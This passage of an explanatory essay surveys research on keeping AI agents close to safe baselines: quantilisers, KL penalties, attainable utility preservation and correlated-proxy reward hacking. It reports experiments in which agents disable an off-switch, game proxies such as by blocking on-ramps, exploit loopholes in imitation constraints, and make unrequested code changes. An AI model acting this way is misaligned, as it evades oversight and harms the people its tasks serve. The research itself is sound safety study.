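Choosing from the top tenth is much better than choosing any plan at random, but choosing from the top hundredth is worse than doing nothing. The judge's average error is 0.11, so the formula gives the same true gains as the last column. Designers who knew the average error could safely set q to 0.1. This error is hard to find out, because someone who checked 100 plans at random would have only about a 10% chance of including the bad one, and would otherwise conclude that the judge makes no mistakes.

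Limiting the optimiser in this way also reduces performance. If people would produce a brilliant plan only once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q at one in a million has at most a one in a million chance of choosing it. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build.

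### Why inaction can't be the base

It would be convenient to use inaction as the base distribution, since its harm relative to doing nothing is zero. But the base would then give every other plan a probability of 0, and

P(π) ≤ 0 / q = 0

for every plan except doing nothing. The quantiliser would never act, however small q was, just like an agent under a KL penalty for departing from inaction.

Mixing some activity into the base doesn't help. Suppose the base does nothing 99% of the time and otherwise picks a plan as a person would. If the designers want the AI to choose from the top tenth of a person's plans, and all of those rank above inaction, they have to set q to 0.001. If a person's plans have an expected harm of h, the base has an expected harm of 0.01h, and the limit on the AI's expected harm is 0.01h/0.001 = 10h. Using the person's plans alone with q = 0.1 gives the same limit.

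A quantiliser therefore needs a reference policy that takes actions and whose harm people already find tolerable. The AI can still fall back on inaction if it expects no gain from any choice of q, but it has to draw its plans from that reference policy.

Ordinary behaviour may also do more harm than it seems to. Taylor pointed out that small actions can have large and unpredictable effects over time, some good and some bad. Suppose a typical action eventually does 5 units of good and 5 units of harm, so the two cancel out. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could do up to 500 units of harm, with no guarantee that the good would also increase.

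The limit also weakens if the AI makes many choices and applies it to each one separately. Suppose the base picks one of two options with equal probability at every step, and q is ½. The AI can then take whichever option it ranks higher. After 20 steps, it could be certain to follow a sequence that the base would follow only about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). Each choice looks ordinary, but the limit on total harm has grown from twice the base's harm to about a million times it. To avoid this, designers would have to apply a single limit to the whole series of choices, which leaves the AI much less freedom at each step.

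### Staying close to an imitation

In practice, the base would probably be an AI trained to imitate people, because nobody can write down how likely a person is to choose each plan. Companies already do something similar when they train language models, rewarding the model for good answers and penalising it for drifting from an earlier model that only predicts text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the new model to its probability under the earlier one, averaged over the new model's actions. A quantiliser's KL divergence from its base is log(1/q), or about 4.6 when q = 0.01.

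Cohen and colleagues explain why keeping an AI close to an imitation of a trusted person gives weak protection. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitation assigns it a 1% probability. The imitation still predicts the person very well, with an error of only −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01. An AI that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from the person, because the AI sometimes does what the person never would.

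Careful imitation makes this problem worse in new situations. An ideal imitator assigns probability to different hypotheses about how the person might behave in circumstances it has never seen. One hypothesis is that the person will carry on as usual. Another is that the person will behave normally until some new event E, and from then on do whatever earns the AI the most reward. Nothing the person did before E counts against the second hypothesis. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, the imitator gives it a probability about a million times lower, but not zero.

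An AI that penalises departures from this imitator can exploit that small probability by waiting for E and then switching to the policy that maximises its reward. The switch adds about log(2²⁰) ≈ 13.9 to its KL divergence from the imitator, in total over its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. More training data hardly helps, because there will nearly always be some simple event that has not happened yet.

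The same kind of hypothesis protects Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. That agent plans for the worst hypothesis, so a model that fits all the evidence until E and then predicts disaster makes it avoid E. The imitator averages over all hypotheses instead, and one that fits all the evidence until E and then predicts reckless behaviour allows the AI to behave recklessly.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Its reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral, an ordinary language model, to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies from the student and a steady, middling reward. It used most of its allowed divergence at the start to establish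 the silence, after which staying silent added very little. A third model rated the original Mixtral's conversations above this agent's 89% of the time, and above the limit-10 agent's 85% of the time.

A limit of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the base model that imitated them. The experiment supports only part of the theory. The silence was simple and easy to reach, as the theory predicts, but both models were too weak to show the more dangerous failure, in which the AI searches for whatever earns the most reward.

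A quantiliser built on an imitation has the same weakness. If people would never choose some harmful plan but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.001, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may choose it 10% of the time. The designers would have to measure how harmful the imitation itself is, including in situations nobody has yet seen.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, an imitator that averaged them would take it about 2.3% of the time, while the pessimistic imitator would never take it. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among those considered, an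 AI that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator is at least as close to the person.

This repairs the guarantee, but the AI has to stop and ask when the models disagree and can't act very differently from how people might act, so it gives up some of the advantage of being superhuman. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention training several models and comparing their predictions, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

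## What have experiments with baselines shown?

No one appears to have published an experiment that requires a superhuman planner's plans to beat doing nothing. A direct test would need a planner whose plans people can't fully check, and a way to find out afterwards whether those plans were better than doing nothing. The closest experiments use weaker agents in settings where the researchers know the true score. Some penalise an agent for departing from inaction. Others compare the agent with a competent reference policy, as the insulin simulations did, or test whether language models can tell when they should do nothing.

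*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects mostly uses inaction as a reference point for measuring change, not as a level of performance an agent has to beat. An agent may do well in such an experiment because it changed little, so a good result doesn't show that it left anyone better off.

### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty of this kind is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested in very small simulated worlds. They reasoned that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

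The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and Q_i(s, ∅) is how well it could achieve the same goal after doing nothing for one step. Suppose two auxiliary goals each have a value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and values of 8 and 11 if it acts. The absolute changes add up to 3 out of a total of 20, so the penalty is 0.15λ.

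The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this.

Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, four of them from earlier work, each with one tempting mistake. An agent earned 1 point for finishing its task and lost 2 points for making the mistake, but it couldn't observe the loss. Finishing the task and making the mistake therefore scored −1, worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome.

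| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Doesn't block a pallet meant for someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Baseline: starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Baseline: inaction from the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Baseline: inaction from the current step | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
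| The same, but only losses count | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The failures match the arguments about interference and offsetting. The auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate grid five of them were enough.

The full version of AUP passed the off-switch grid only because it looked several steps ahead. A simpler version, which compared the action with a single step of inaction, disabled the switch. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step with later points discounted by 0.4% per step, then staying on forever is worth 1/0.004 = 250 points. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so it loses only 1 point by waiting. The one-step comparison therefore gives disabling the switch a penalty of 1, even though the action really gains 250.

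The strength of the penalty, λ, also mattered. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to 0. The total change then equalled the penalty's denominator, so finishing the task gave a net reward of 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### A larger world

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for making grey patterns or removing red ones. Its reward ignored green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects as damage to these, comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

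The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Make grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Make grey patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

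Agents that did less damage didn't always earn less reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the AUP penalty happened to help the agent learn, a benefit that might not carry over to an agent that already plans well. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task it usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing by itself.

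"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from images of random play. Using four or eight goals worked worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. In separate runs, side effects tended to rise with the number of different levels, but AUP still did less damage than the unpenalised agent. With a much stronger penalty, the AUP agent stopped moving.

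### The version for very capable agents

Random auxiliary goals may not restrain a much more capable agent. It could build a device that keeps its ability to achieve those goals constant, then gain power without penalty. Turner therefore proposed a variant that penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own stated goal. He compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines.

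Other researchers objected that the reward and the penalty then pull directly against each other, so the agent either does nothing or simply optimises. A simplified case shows why. If a plan improves the agent's prospects on its goal by G, and the penalty is λ times the same G, the plan scores

G − λG = (1 − λ) · G

The agent prefers the plan with the largest G when λ is below 1 and prefers to do nothing when λ is above 1, so no value of λ makes it choose a modest plan.

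The critics also doubted that the factory rule had a clear meaning, since repairing a broken machine or lengthening shifts might count as an upgrade. And the variant could miss disasters that don't make the agent more powerful. It might penalize an AI that designs viruses for reading biology textbooks but not for letting a virus escape. Turner accepted that the equations worked less well than he had hoped, but thought the idea behind them was sound. At the time of this exchange, the variant had passed only a small off-switch test. One critic suggested a better test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, an agent using the variant would have to choose the first option, and not just switch between the other two as λ changes.

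### Letting λ adjust itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, brought the AUP penalty to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of weaker models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σ | q_i(a) − q_i(a₀) |

where U is the agent's own score, q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, λ changes according to whether the action did harm:

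new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss lies between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after each harmful action and slightly less cautious after each harmless one.

One experiment tested a baseline in two text adventure games, with ten runs of 100 steps in each. The games don't let a player do nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations, such as lying or stealing. The loss counted only violations beyond those of that option.

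| Setting | Violations, game 1 | Reward, game 1 | Violations, game 2 | Reward, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In the first game the agent could avoid many violations without losing reward, but in the second it lost about a fifth or more of its reward. A study of coding agents found similar agreement between the targets and the results.

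Overman and Bayati also compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the self-adjusting agent did less harm than the fixed-λ agent (61 units against 88) and spent less time standing still. In winter it explored more cells (36 against 19) but also did more harm (55 units against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. The result also shows that an agent aiming for a given rate of harm becomes bolder when the world gets safer.

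Their guarantee says that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the second term is 9/n. With a target of 5%, the guarantee is 14% after 100 steps and about 5.1% after 10,000. No assumption about the agent's motives is necessary, but somebody has to observe each loss, and the default has to be harmless. The rule also learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where the first loss may be the last.

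### Doing worse than a reference policy

The closest formal and experimental support for requiring a plan to beat doing nothing comes from work that uses a competent policy, rather than inaction, as the baseline. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

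In one traffic simulator, an AI controls a few of the cars and is rewarded for average speed, a proxy for the true reward. It learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Average speed goes up, but the true reward falls far below that of ordinary driving.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the reference:

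(true gain)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_P − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are measured from the reference policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The last term measures distance:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the new policy spends taking action a in situation s, and μ₀(s, a) is the reference policy's share. A policy that spends all its time on something the reference does 1% of the time has a χ² of 99.

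One can see where the penalty comes from by splitting the proxy in two. With both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy,

proxy = r · true + √(1 − r²) · noise

where the noise has no correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. An optimiser can raise the proxy through either part. The most that any policy can gain from the noise is √χ², and the theorem assumes that it gains all of that.

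Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6.

| New policy | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 |
| Drastic | 1.5 | 3 | (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.375 |

A designer could use this as an acceptance test and keep the reference policy unless the guaranteed gain is above zero. The drastic policy fails this test despite its larger proxy gain. As in the worst-case derivation, uncertainty about the goal leads to a penalty on change. The advantage here is that the designer only needs to know how well the proxy tracks the true reward in familiar situations, which people could estimate by rating a sample of ordinary behaviour, and doesn't have to limit how wrong the proxy could be in every strange situation.

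Like the KL penalty and the quantiliser, the theorem requires a reference policy that acts. If the reference is inaction, χ² is infinite for any policy that acts. The correlation is also undefined if the reward under inaction never varies.

A competent reference policy also makes the comparison more demanding. Giving no insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes is disastrous, so almost any treatment beats it, and it would be a terrible fallback if a plan failed the test. Beating an established treatment is much more meaningful, and that treatment is a safe fallback. But a competent policy must already exist, and there may not be one for the tasks where people most want a superhuman optimiser.

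### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated environments. Besides traffic, these were:

- A pandemic, where the AI sets restrictions and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- Insulin dosing, where the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- A chatbot, where a small model's ratings are the proxy and a larger model's ratings stand in for the true reward.
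- A grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin. The KL penalty compares the policies' probabilities for individual actions, while the theorem's χ² penalty compares how often they visit each state.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
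|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy always did worse than the reference policy without a penalty and better with the χ² penalty. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic, where the best policy was probably far from the reference.

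The insulin results show that the choice of distance measure matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost identical to the reference when the two are compared action by action, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on how often the policy visits each state detects this difference.

These experiments support the penalty more directly than they support a veto, because the penalty shaped each policy during training and nobody then accepted or rejected the result. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the best penalty strength for each method, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. They found that the χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who didn't know the true reward would have some room for error in choosing one.

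Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. With the rewards in standard deviations, their lower limit is

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

where g is the proxy gain. For the modest policy above it gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. In their experiments the method beat the earlier one on worst-case reward in all five environments. As an acceptance test, however, it would change nothing. Squaring and rearranging shows that both limits are above zero exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²) · χ²), so they accept the same policies.

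A more critical follow-up, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), compares three policies in small grids: a safe one, one that exploits the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength ranks the third above the other two, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also rules out the real improvement. The robot with the slow detour round the vase had the same problem. The theorem still holds in such cases, but the designer is left with the reference policy.

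### Language models that should leave things alone

Doing nothing is sometimes the right choice for a software agent. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The correct response was to leave the code unchanged. The models changed it anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, sometimes after finding that the bug was gone.

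Telling the models that they could leave the code alone raised the share of correct decisions to do so from 65% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling them only to reproduce the bug first did not help, and neither did giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think.

When the earlier fix was incomplete, the same instruction made both models wrongly do nothing more often. Sonnet's rate rose from 71% to 81% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 77% to 94%. So part of the improvement came from the models being more willing to do nothing, not from better judgement about when that was right.

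Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured how often agents act when they shouldn't and fail to act when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task and either decline the other or ask a question about it. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair right. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they shouldn't have. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only asked for information.

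Some models stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven cancelled the flight before noticing that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. When the reason to stop came up during a task, 74% of the failures happened after the model had seen it. As with the half-replaced water software, falling back on inaction protects people only if the agent does it before breaking anything.

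Simple instructions can still help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit when they were unsure. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Models also differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs with such a change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two finished similar shares of their tasks. Newer models may do better on these tests. For now, the results are a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of whether its plan beats doing nothing.

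### When researchers know the true reward

Small environments are useful for exposing bad designs. If an agent blocks a pallet in a grid of a few dozen squares because its baseline is the starting state, there is no reason to expect the same baseline to work in a city. Small environments also allow fair comparisons, since researchers can change the baseline and keep everything else the same. And they can show that a guarantee is useful in practice, as the traffic and insulin results do.

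Passing a gridworld test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The designers of a gridworld decide in advance what counts as damage, whereas the baseline requirement is supposed to protect people from damage nobody has thought of. The agents were also too weak to build a device that keeps their auxiliary goals constant, so their good behaviour can't show that the penalty would work on an agent that could build one.

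Even the true reward may be a proxy, though a better one. In the chatbot experiment, a larger model supplied the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the policy trained on that reward because the larger model could also be exploited with enough optimisation.
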